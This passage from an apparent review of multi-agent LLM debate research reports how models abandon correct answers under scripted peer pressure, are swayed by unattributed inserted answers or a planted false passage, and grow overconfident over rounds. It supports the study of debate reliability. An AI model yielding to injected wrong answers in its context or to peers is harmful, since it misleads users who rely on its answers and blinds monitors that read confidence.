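Entropy is zero if every sample gives the same option, and 0.97 bits if the samples split 60 to 40 between two options. The researchers then had the model answer once more, suggested a new wrong option in the role of a user rather than a peer, and asked whether it would switch.

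On economics questions, the models switched answers 10.1% of the time on average when their samples had all matched and 37.6% when they hadn't. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 7.0% to 77.2%. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 5.5% to 21.9% on economics but only from 16.6% to 18.1% on medical diagnosis, so uncertainty doesn't fully explain the switching. Guo and colleagues counted every change, so these rates include switches from one wrong answer to another.

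In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured how often 23 open models gave up initially correct answers when four scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. The models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 54.8% on graduate-level science and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts without listing options. Models with higher accuracy on MMLU yielded less, but a model's size made no difference. On SimpleQA, models yielded more often when the answer was a number (77.5%) or a date (74.4%) than when it was a person's name (59.8%).

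Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. To exclude some of these guesses, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at correct answers that the model had also kept against a single wrong peer. Four wrong peers still reversed 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on graduate-level science questions. These rates may understate how often a model gives up answers it knows, because the filter also favors answers on which the model was unusually resistant to peers.

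In the same study, harmful revision fell from 22.8% to 18.6% on MMLU and from 71.0% to 58.3% on SimpleQA when the four peers stated their answer with high certainty instead of plainly. Assertive wording did more damage in Ni's experiments, but those compared a plain "The answer is B" with a hedged sentence. The two results are compatible if a plain statement persuades more than either a hedge or an emphatic claim, in which case Model C might have been more persuasive without its stated 99% confidence.

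### Sticking to an answer and overreacting to contradiction

In a debate, a model usually sees its own previous answer next to its peers' answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured the effect of each separately. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, which had to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. After the model answered, a second prompt showed it an answer attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. This adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree or disagree at any stated accuracy. The model could see its own first answer in some trials, while in others the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

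Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its original answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Showing the model its original answer also raised its token-level confidence in that answer by about 0.21, although this added no new information.

With the first answer hidden, the researchers could compare the model's reaction to contradiction with Bayes' rule. Suppose the model has confidence $c$ in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option. The model's confidence in its original answer should become

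$$c' = \frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a}$$

This is above one half exactly when $c$ is greater than $a$, so an ideal reasoner keeps its answer whenever its own confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. If it is 80% confident and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer.

When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have, compared with 1.1 times when the adviser agreed. In the example, a fall 2.58 times as large would leave the model's confidence at about 37%, and it would switch answers. The next table shows how confident Gemma needed to be to keep its answer at least half the time, alongside the ideal level.

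| Accuracy of the disagreeing adviser | Confidence an ideal reasoner needs to keep its answer | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the adviser is right 50% of the time, which is chance level with two options. Gemma usually switched unless it was more than 77% confident, even though the prompt included a note that 50% was chance level. GPT-4o also tended to stick to visible answers and overreact to contradiction.

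On a very easy task, the model changed its answer 8.8% of the time when the answer was left in place, but 74.5% of the time when Kumaran and colleagues secretly replaced it with a wrong one, so the model wasn't just copying the answer it saw. Seeing an answer made the model more likely to keep it only when the prompt presented the answer as its own. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%).

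In Ni's experiments, by contrast, a model's earlier reasoning protected it about equally well when it was attributed to another participant. The results may differ because Ni's model could reread its reasoning, while Gemma saw only an answer letter, which mattered mainly because Gemma had chosen it.

### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compares harmful revisions, from a correct answer to a wrong one, with beneficial revisions, from a wrong answer to the correct one, in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,500 questions alone, then read one-line answers from six scripted peers, such as "I go with (B)", and answered again with its first answer still visible. The six peers either all gave the correct answer or all gave the same wrong answer, except in a mixed condition, where three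 gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| Model | Harmful revision: mixed peers → all wrong | Beneficial revision: mixed peers → all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

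Harmful revision, from a correct answer to a wrong one, rose by 47.3 percentage points when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, while beneficial revision rose by only 18.8 points when they unanimously gave the correct one. Qu and colleagues offer two possible explanations besides models being more easily swayed by wrong answers. The peers gave no reasons, and an answer alone may make a model doubt its correct answer without helping it solve a problem it got wrong. The questions also differed, since models could make beneficial revisions only on questions they first got wrong, which are probably harder.

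The four models also differ so much that the average describes none of them well. Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong, and Gemma rarely followed one. Mistral showed the opposite asymmetry, as beneficial revision rose by 15.5 points and harmful revision by 9.6.

The choice of baseline also contributes to the gap. In the mixed condition, the correct answer already had three votes and each wrong answer had at most one. Those votes would tend to keep harmful revision low and beneficial revision high, which would leave harmful revision more room to rise than beneficial revision.

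*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, supports this explanation. It used the same questions and the same four models, plus two smaller ones. In the baseline, the model was asked to double-check its answer, with no peers. Six people who all gave the same wrong answer raised harmful revision from 10.3% to 57.4%, and six who all gave the correct answer raised beneficial revision from 7.6% to 55.5%. These increases are nearly equal, at 47.1 and 47.9 percentage points, so the asymmetry disappears. The wrong answer was always the model's most likely wrong option, which should have made it especially persuasive.

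On this evidence, the small models followed wrong peers about as readily as correct ones. This is still a serious weakness, because debate relies on correct answers being more persuasive than wrong ones.

Peers who unanimously give a wrong answer also influence models that were wrong from the start. In the study by Qu and colleagues, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to the peers' wrong answer. A group whose members began with different mistakes could therefore settle on one of them, and their agreement would look like independent support.

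The researchers also varied how many of the six peers committed to an answer, with those who committed split evenly between right and wrong answers. The rest said they were unsure. Models changed 34.9% of their answers when all six peers committed, and 25.3% even when none did and nobody had suggested an alternative. Because unsure peers gave no answer, the comparison shows the effect of offering an answer, not of sounding confident about it.

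### Changing an answer without any peers

If a model would have changed its answer anyway, its peers didn't persuade it. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then reconsidered its first answer to those questions under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

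The copies changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Of the 2,436 answers that changed after a copy saw only its peers' answers, 55.1% also changed when the copy reconsidered alone, without peer pressure. Another 5.5% changed to an answer that no peer had given. Hao and colleagues count only the remaining 39.4% as conformity in the strict sense, where the copy kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing it.

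This strict count may be too low, because a peer could have influenced which option a model switched to even if the model would have changed its answer anyway. The control result also depends on how the prompt is worded. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Other models differed even more from one another. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its MMLU-Pro answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. The GPT-4o percentages therefore can't be used as a general correction for other experiments.

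The 960 cases of strict conformity included 349 corrections, 295 harmful revisions and 316 changes from one wrong answer to another. Corrections had fewer chances because almost half of the copies that stuck to a wrong answer when alone had no peer with the correct one. A fairer comparison includes wrong answers only where at least one peer was right, and adjusts for how many peers supported the copy's first answer. On that basis, after seeing their peers' answers, copies with a wrong answer switched to a correct one in 33.1% of cases, and copies with a correct answer switched to a wrong one in about 24.4%.

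So GPT-4o was easier to correct than to mislead. The contrast with Qu and colleagues' results could be because GPT-4o is stronger than the models they tested, or because its peers gave real answers instead of scripted ones. Even so, exchanging arguments did not make the group's majority vote more accurate. Compared with reconsidering alone, seeing the peers' reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

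Giving reasons can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Hao and colleagues selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed especially easy to mislead and gave it one peer with a fixed wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when the peer stated only the answer, and in 64.8% when the peer also insisted that it was correct. With a plausible false explanation, the rate rose to 87.0%. The same explanations misled DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus more than the answer alone did. Insisting had a clearer effect on Qwen3-Plus, raising adoption from 23.4% to 37.8%.

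### A wrong answer with no speaker

A peer's message could change a model's answer because it comes from a peer or because of the answer it contains. To test the effect of the answer alone, Hu and Qu let a model answer, showed it six lines that each read "The answer is X", with no name or source, and asked again. The next table shows how often the six models gave up a correct answer under this and other conditions.

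| What the model saw before answering again | Harmful revision |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The wrong answer caused more harmful revision with no speaker than when six numbered people gave it, so this experiment provides no evidence that ordinary peers added pressure. The expert panel did add some, but the rate without the experts was still 84% of the rate with them. Harmful revision was only 15.2% when the six lines named an option that didn't exist, so the models were responding to the particular answer, not just to the extra text.

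Repeating the answer wasn't necessary either. In a smaller test with two of the models, a single sentence giving a wrong answer reversed 91.6% of correct answers when it was unattributed and 51.3% when it came from one named speaker. The researchers suggest that models treat an inserted answer as evidence and the source changes how much weight they give it. Consistent with this, labeling the inserted lines as an unrelated random string reduced their effect considerably, though they still changed about half of the answers.

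This means that a high rate of harmful revision isn't good evidence of anything like social pressure, and that an unattributed line in a search result or a log file might mislead a model just as easily. A wrong peer is still harmful, because the model gives up its correct answer, and in a real debate the peer is the one that puts the wrong answer in the prompt. All six models have at most 9 billion parameters, though, and in Ni's experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, a bare wrong answer had much smaller effects.

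Labels can still matter when they show a model whether a peer belongs to its group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer given by all seven of their peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even when the groups were meaningless, a model assigned to Group Blue adopted a wrong answer from Group Green only 4.2% of the time. The model ignored these peers because of their label rather than their mistake, so it would presumably have ignored a correct answer from them too.

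### What remains of the original answer

A model may also adopt its peers' answer while still representing information that supports its own. Ni and Zou (2026) looked for this in *Silent Dissent*, using questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to identify the country as Spain and then recall that Spain's capital is Madrid. Spain is the "bridge", and it never appears in the text. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome.

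The researchers then examined the model's activations as it began its second answer, using the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activations in an intermediate layer are leading toward. They measured how often the original bridge was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity of the same kind. A score of zero would mean that the two appeared equally often.

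| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Bridge score after giving in | Gave in, own answer hidden | Bridge score after giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

After giving in, three of the four models clearly still represented the original bridge when they could see their own earlier answers, and all four did when those answers were hidden. In the hidden case, they couldn't have worked backwards from the earlier answer, so they must have worked out the bridge again from the question, even while giving an answer that didn't fit it. Hiding the earlier answers also made Llama give in less often and the other three models give in more often, with a large increase for Qwen3.5-4B.

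Ni and Zou also tested whether the bridge could still affect the answer. When they strengthened it in the activations of models that had given in, the original answer became the most likely in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B. Strengthening an unrelated bridge had the same effect in 8% and 9% of cases, respectively. Neither Gemma nor Llama returned to its original answer in this test. The original knowledge was still usable in the two Qwen models, but for Gemma and Llama the evidence shows only that it was present.

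The bridge scores don't measure the share of models that secretly disagreed. A model can represent Spain without believing that the answer is Madrid, and on average these models also represented the bridge linked to their peers' answer. A low score doesn't prove that a model was persuaded, either. When a coordinator told the models which answer to give regardless of what they believed, the original bridge mostly disappeared from the readings, although nobody had argued against it. The study does show that models can agree with their peers in a debate and still keep much of their original knowledge. But reading that knowledge didn't provide a better way to vote. When copies of each model debated freely, their stated answers in the first round of revision were at least as accurate as answers inferred from their activations.

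### How sure a converted model looks

Models that give up a correct answer show little sign of doubt in their token-level confidence, so checking it would do little to help a group catch harmful revisions. In the experiments by Hu and Qu, these models assigned their new wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, and the probability was above 0.9 in 77.1% of cases. Before seeing the inserted lines, they had assigned an average of 0.06 to the wrong answer and 0.90 to the correct one.

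High initial confidence protected these small models less than the studies of uncertainty might suggest. Even when they had given a correct answer a probability above 0.99, six unattributed wrong lines reversed it in 52% to 70% of cases. Initial confidence was a weak predictor of which answers would flip, with a median AUROC of 0.62.

Qu and colleagues asked their models to score their confidence from 1 to 10. The scores were slightly lower after revisions that followed unanimous peers than after revisions that followed mixed ones. The models had apparently adopted the group's answer without becoming more certain of it, but a group could easily miss so small a difference.

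In the Swedish example, a program that checked token-level confidence only after the exchange might find that A and B each assign 1963 a probability of about 0.92. Those figures would not show that both models first answered 1967, or that the case for 1963 came entirely from model C.

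## What happens to errors and confidence over several rounds?

The experiments on whether models give up correct answers mostly cover a single exchange. Debate programs usually run at least two rounds, so when one model changes its answer, the others read the new answer in the next round. Over several rounds, a group could correct its early errors, keep them or spread them, and its confidence can rise in all three cases.

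### Two debaters who both expect to win

It is hard to judge whether a model's rising confidence is justified without knowing how good its arguments are. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) avoids this problem by asking models to estimate their chance of winning a debate. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to 100%, and the average over all debaters should be 50% however well they argue.

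Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, argued assigned sides of six policy motions. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and privately stated its chance of winning after each speech. The two sides wrote their openings at the same time, so they gave their first estimates before reading each other's case. The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four settings.

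| Setting | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model, with a prompt describing the opponent as equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| The same, with each side's figures visible to the other | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Two copies, with a prompt giving the chance of winning as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

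In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished more than 75% confident that they would win. This never happened when the prompt told the models that their odds were even. That prompt removed the initial overconfidence on average, but confidence still rose once the debate began. Most of the rise came with the rebuttal, and the final increase of 1.3 points was not statistically significant.

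The rise in average confidence is more revealing than the high starting point. If both sides weighed the same arguments correctly, anything that raised one side's chance of winning would lower the other's by the same amount, and the average would not change. But when each model gave its figure, it had seen its own latest speech and not its opponent's, which could make its case look stronger than it was. A model told that it was facing a copy of itself could have adjusted for this.

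These debaters also had to defend an assigned side, and they estimated their chance of winning, not the chance that a factual answer was right. A model free to change its answer could behave differently.

### More confident and more accurate

In *CRAwDAD*, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated 10,112 questions about cause and effect, and either model could change its answer. For each question, one model, chosen at random, answered first, and the other checked its reasoning for flaws. If they agreed, the debate ended. If not, the first model could defend or revise its answer, and the second could reply once more.

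In one question, talent and hard work both helped students get into elite institutions, and the two had a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that talent affects how hard these students work. Qwen3 replied that selection alone could produce the correlation, since a less talented student needs to work harder to be admitted. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this and corrected its answer.

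Over the whole set, debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. Confidence also rose, often by a lot when a model changed its mind. A model that defended its answer against criticism didn't lose confidence. When the second model agreed immediately, it was very confident even if the first had been less sure.

The models started out about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Debate still corrected 577 wrong answers that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence. A model should become more confident when it moves from a wrong answer to a right one, so a rise in confidence doesn't by itself mean that a debate has gone wrong.

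It isn't clear how reliable such corrections are, because the count of 577 comes without the number of confident errors that survived. The prompt also told the first model to be more self-confident, which probably put more answers above 90%. The study had no condition in which the models reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed many answers without any peers, so some of the improvement might have happened without debate. Still, the setting was favorable to debate because the two models differed, one had explicit instructions to look for flaws, and the questions had formal solutions that it could check.

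### Does confidence become less informative?

Debate can raise everyone's confidence and still be useful if confidence rises more for right answers than for wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured this in teams of ten copies of a small model. The copies answered hard arithmetic or exam questions over three rounds. In the debates, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, confidence figures and shortened reasoning. In one control, the copies revised their own answers alone, and in another they read reasoning about unrelated problems.

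The table shows how much higher average stated confidence was for right answers than for wrong ones in the third round. Confidence is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and questions | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B, arithmetic | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, exams | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
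| Ministral 3 8B, exams | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exams | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The gap was smaller after debate than after revising alone in all six comparisons. But unrelated reasoning reduced it about as much, so peer pressure may not be the cause, and having more text in the prompt could be enough.

On arithmetic, Ministral's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. After three rounds of debate, its copies stated an average confidence of 98.1 and got 14.4% of the answers right. The copies that revised alone stated almost the same confidence, 97.9, but got 37.3% right. A program that monitored only stated confidence could not have detected that debate had cut accuracy by more than half.

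On 100 occasions, the Ministral team reached the right answer when its copies revised alone but not when they debated. In 96 of those debates, at least one copy had already been right in the first round, and in 56 a majority had. With Qwen on the exam questions, debate instead increased agreement without increasing accuracy. Agreement was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after revising alone, while the team's accuracy was 60.7% after debate and 66.7% after revising alone.

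Stated confidence was only weakly related to correctness before the copies exchanged anything, so debate could not weaken the relationship much. The correlation at that point was between 0.02 and 0.17, depending on the model, and 79% to 96% of the stated confidence figures were exactly 100.

A newer model had a similar problem. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. They judged separately, then read one another's arguments and judged again. Their second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with whether they were right. Judgments made with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those made with 60% to 70% confidence.

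This is evidence that confidence persisted, but not that debate made it less informative. The AUROC of the copies' confidence rose from 0.535 to 0.606 between the rounds, though both values are poor. Because the copies were the same model reading the same evidence, the second round added few new arguments. A typical reply was very close in meaning to something they had already written in the first.

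### How one exchange changes a belief

Small changes can add up to a large one if every exchange pushes in the same direction. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested this with eight open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The study used 45 claims, of which 15 were true, 15 were false but widely believed (such as the claim that goldfish remember things for only three seconds), and 15 had no settled answer.

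The experiment asks the model how likely a claim is to be true, as a two-digit percentage. Instead of using the one number the model would write, it averages all 100 possible numbers by their probabilities. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two digits and $x$ is the resulting belief, then

$$x = \frac{1}{99} \sum_{d_1=0}^{9} \sum_{d_2=0}^{9} (10 d_1 + d_2)\, P(d_1)\, P(d_2 \mid d_1)$$

Suppose a model gives "80" a probability of 0.6 and "20" a probability of 0.4. Its belief is (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20) / 99, or about 0.57. The method uses token probabilities to measure the model's stated confidence without the randomness of sampling a single number.

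To measure one exchange, Dhayalkar put an earlier answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it. The prompt then reported another participant's estimate and asked for an updated one. Both numbers took seven values from 5% to 95%, in every combination. If the model starts at $x_i$, reads a peer's estimate $x_j$ and moves to $x_i'$, the weight it gives the peer is

$$\lambda = \frac{x_i' - x_i}{x_j - x_i}$$

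A language model that moves from 0.20 to 0.35 after reading a peer's estimate of 0.80 has covered a quarter of the distance, so the weight it gives the peer's estimate is 0.25. In classical models of opinion, people average their views, so the weight always lies between 0 and 1. But in 5% to 24% of exchanges with a clear disagreement, depending on the language model, the weight was negative, meaning the model moved away from its peer's estimate.

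The same measurements show whether an exchange changes the average belief of the pair. Let $f(x_i, x_j)$ be the new belief of a model that starts at $x_i$ and reads $x_j$. When the two models read each other's estimates, their average shifts by

$$b = \frac{f(x_i, x_j) + f(x_j, x_i)}{2} - \frac{x_i + x_j}{2}$$

Suppose two models start with confidence of 0.20 and 0.80 in the claim and end at 0.35 and 0.69. They have moved closer together, but their average confidence has also risen from 0.50 to 0.52, so $b$ is 0.02.

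### From a small drift to certainty

Suppose every round shifts the group's average belief by the same positive amount $b$. After one round, the average is $m(0) + b$, after two it is $m(0) + 2b$, and so on until it reaches the maximum of 1. After $T$ rounds,

$$m(T) = \min\{1,\; m(0) + Tb\}$$

With $b = 0.02$, a group that starts at 0.30 reaches 0.50 after 10 rounds, 0.90 after 30 and certainty after 35. A group that starts at 0.70 reaches certainty after 15. The starting belief affects only how long this takes, and the formula doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. If $b$ is negative, the group moves toward 0 in the same way.

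The next table gives the average drift in a single exchange and the outcome for large simulated groups discussing false claims.

| Model | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Simulated groups on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | Believed them |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | Believed them |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | Rejected them |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | Mostly believed them |
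| Gemma 3 4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | Mostly believed them |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | Rejected them |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | Rejected them |
| Mistral 7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | Rejected them |

The two smallest models drifted upward by about the same amount on true and false claims, so they were probably just agreeing with whatever claim they discussed. Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 drifted upward on true claims and downward on false ones, as a group should if it uses its knowledge. Qwen2.5 3B also rejected the false claims, but its real groups also finished below 0.5 on one true claim.

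The formula fails for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Their average drift on false claims was slightly negative, so their groups should have rejected those claims, but 83% and 88% of their simulated runs ended in belief. The averages cover 15 false claims and four wordings of the peer's message, while the group experiments used only two of those claims. Drift can also vary with a group's current belief, and a group doesn't spend equal time at every level of belief. A constant $b$ therefore helps show how small changes add up, but it can't replace measuring how a group behaves.

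### What the study simulated

Dhayalkar found the same split in groups of 12 real models run for eight rounds. The average belief in false claims ended at 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.79 for Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.14 for Llama, 0.35 for Gemma 2 and 0.47 for Mistral. Changing who could read whom moved the final belief by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

The groups of 10,000 were simulated because running that many real models would have cost too much. A program looked up each agent's next belief in the table of measured exchanges, filling in values between the measured points. Each simulation ran for 30 rounds, and in some, 10% of the agents stayed at 95% belief whatever they read. These agents moved the final average by at most 0.15 but often prevented the group from agreeing. For Llama, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero.

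The results for different wordings also come only from simulation, because the real groups used neutral messages. The neutral version gave only the peer's estimate. The assertive version described the peer as highly confident and had it claim certainty, the hedged one had it say it was guessing, and the long one added words but no certainty. The table shows the average final belief.

| Model | Neutral | Assertive | Hedged | Long |
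|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.946 | 0.777 | 0.958 | 0.953 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.904 | 0.946 | 0.873 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.445 | 0.299 | 0.607 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.763 | 0.481 | 0.488 | 0.732 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.811 | 0.484 | 0.532 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.543 | 0.350 | 0.494 | 0.542 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.603 | 0.417 | 0.462 | 0.522 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.626 | 0.480 | 0.389 | 0.655 |

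Assertive wording led to a lower final belief than neutral wording in seven of the eight models. This doesn't show that assertive groups were more accurate, because a lower belief is an improvement only if the claim is false, and these averages appear to combine true, false and unsettled claims.

The result also doesn't contradict Ni's finding that a confident wrong answer causes more errors than a hedged one. Ni's notes always supported a wrong answer, whereas an agent in this experiment could be "certain" of any number, including 5%, so assertive wording could strengthen doubt as easily as belief. The agents exchanged only numbers, not reasons, and the experimenter set their starting beliefs. In a real debate, the models start with their own answers and try to justify them.

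### Cascades in which everyone becomes sure

In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) let models exchange reasons as well as verdicts. Groups of seven agents judged whether claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, and each could read the responses of two to six others.

In one debate, seven agents considered the claim that spiders run toward people for protection when they sense danger. At first, four correctly rejected it, with confidence of 0.59 to 0.63, and three accepted it, with confidence of 0.55 to 0.58. Some of those three suggested that a spider might head for the nearest cover, which could happen to be a person. By the third round, all seven accepted the claim, with confidence of 0.71 to 0.80. The researchers call this a "wrong-but-sure" cascade.

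The models did not fully control their own verdicts, because a formula combined each agent's judgment with those of its neighbors. Write $y = 1$ for a verdict of "false" and $y = 0$ for "true", $p$ for stated confidence, and $\alpha$ for the weight on the agent's own view. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, agent $i$ gets the score

$$s_i = \frac{\alpha\, p_i y_i + (1 - \alpha) \sum_j p_j y_j}{\alpha\, p_i + (1 - \alpha) \sum_j p_j}$$

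where the sums run over its neighbors. The program records a verdict of "false" if the score is at least 0.5.

The formula alone can't explain the spider case. At the start, the four correct agents had a combined confidence of 2.43, and the three wrong ones had 1.70. For each correct agent, the other three correct agents' combined confidence was at least 1.80, still more than 1.70, so the first update would have kept all four at the right verdict whatever the value of $\alpha$. The reversal must have come from new judgments or confidence figures that the models wrote after reading one another.

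Other results suggest that reading mattered more than the formula. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives neighbors no weight, but fully connected groups still became unanimous in about three rounds.

Such cascades were not typical. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the accuracy of GPT-4o groups rose from 0.79 with two neighbors to 0.85 with six, and the average time to unanimity fell from 5.1 rounds to 3.4. The difference in accuracy could be noise, since the standard errors were as high as 0.09. More neighbors may make the average group more accurate while leaving it less time to question an early mistake.

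### Why more rounds may not raise accuracy

If debate sometimes corrects errors and sometimes spreads them, its average effect could be zero. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved a version of this in *Debate or Vote*. In their model, each agent gives an answer at random according to its belief about the possible answers, then treats the answers it reads as observations and updates that belief by Bayes' rule.

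A simple case shows how this works. Suppose several copies of a model start with the same belief, and each copy counts every answer in the group, including its own. Represent the belief by a total weight $A$, of which a share $p$ is on the correct answer. After $n$ copies answer, each answer adds a weight of 1 to the option it supports. On average, $np$ of the answers are correct, so the expected new share is

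$$\frac{Ap + np}{A + n} = p$$

In this model, the share of belief on the correct answer is a martingale, which means its expected next value equals its current value. If the total weight is 10 and the share is 60%, five copies will give three correct answers on average, and the new share is 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. The share rises to 73% if all five are right and falls to 47% if only one is, so individual debates move toward the truth or away from it while the average stays the same. The total weight also grows from 10 to 15, so later answers change the belief less. Agents therefore become more settled in their views without becoming more accurate on average.

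A vote can still help, because it combines separate attempts. If three independent models choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If a debate then makes them all agree but leaves each model right 60% of the time, the vote is also right only 60% of the time, because it no longer combines independent answers. If the models instead all copied the initial majority, each would be right 64.8% of the time, but a vote without debate would have been just as accurate.

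Choi and colleagues also compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks and found that majority voting accounted for most of the gains usually credited to debate.

The theorem assumes that agents treat every answer as equal evidence, so a correct proof counts no more than a bare guess. This leaves out the main reason to expect debate to work. In the example about elite institutions, Qwen3 pointed out a specific flaw in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and an agent that recognizes such flaws can improve on average. The small models that drifted upward on every claim violate the assumption differently, because their average belief changes without new evidence. The theorem is best read as a baseline for debates in which the arguments add no useful information to the answers.

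Experiments with mixed groups have produced results above and below that baseline. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after debating, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On MMLU exam questions, seven did worse and three did better. On grade-school math, six did better and four did worse.

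The mix of models also mattered. A group of two Llamas and one Mistral lost about 7 to 8 points on all three kinds of question. A group with one of each model lost 1.2 points on common sense but gained 5.6 on exams and 3.4 on math. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error because each test used 100 questions and five runs. But the pattern makes sense if arguments are more useful in math, where a reader can check each step, than on common-sense questions, where a plausible reason for a wrong answer may be hard to refute.

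### Spreading an error by disagreeing more often

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found that a wrong answer can spread for a reason other than an unusually persuasive source. Three copies of a model debated a question after one of them had read a false passage that pointed to a wrong answer. Its prompt did not warn that the passage might be false, and none of the copies was told to deceive. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and the questions covered common sense, facts and moral judgment.

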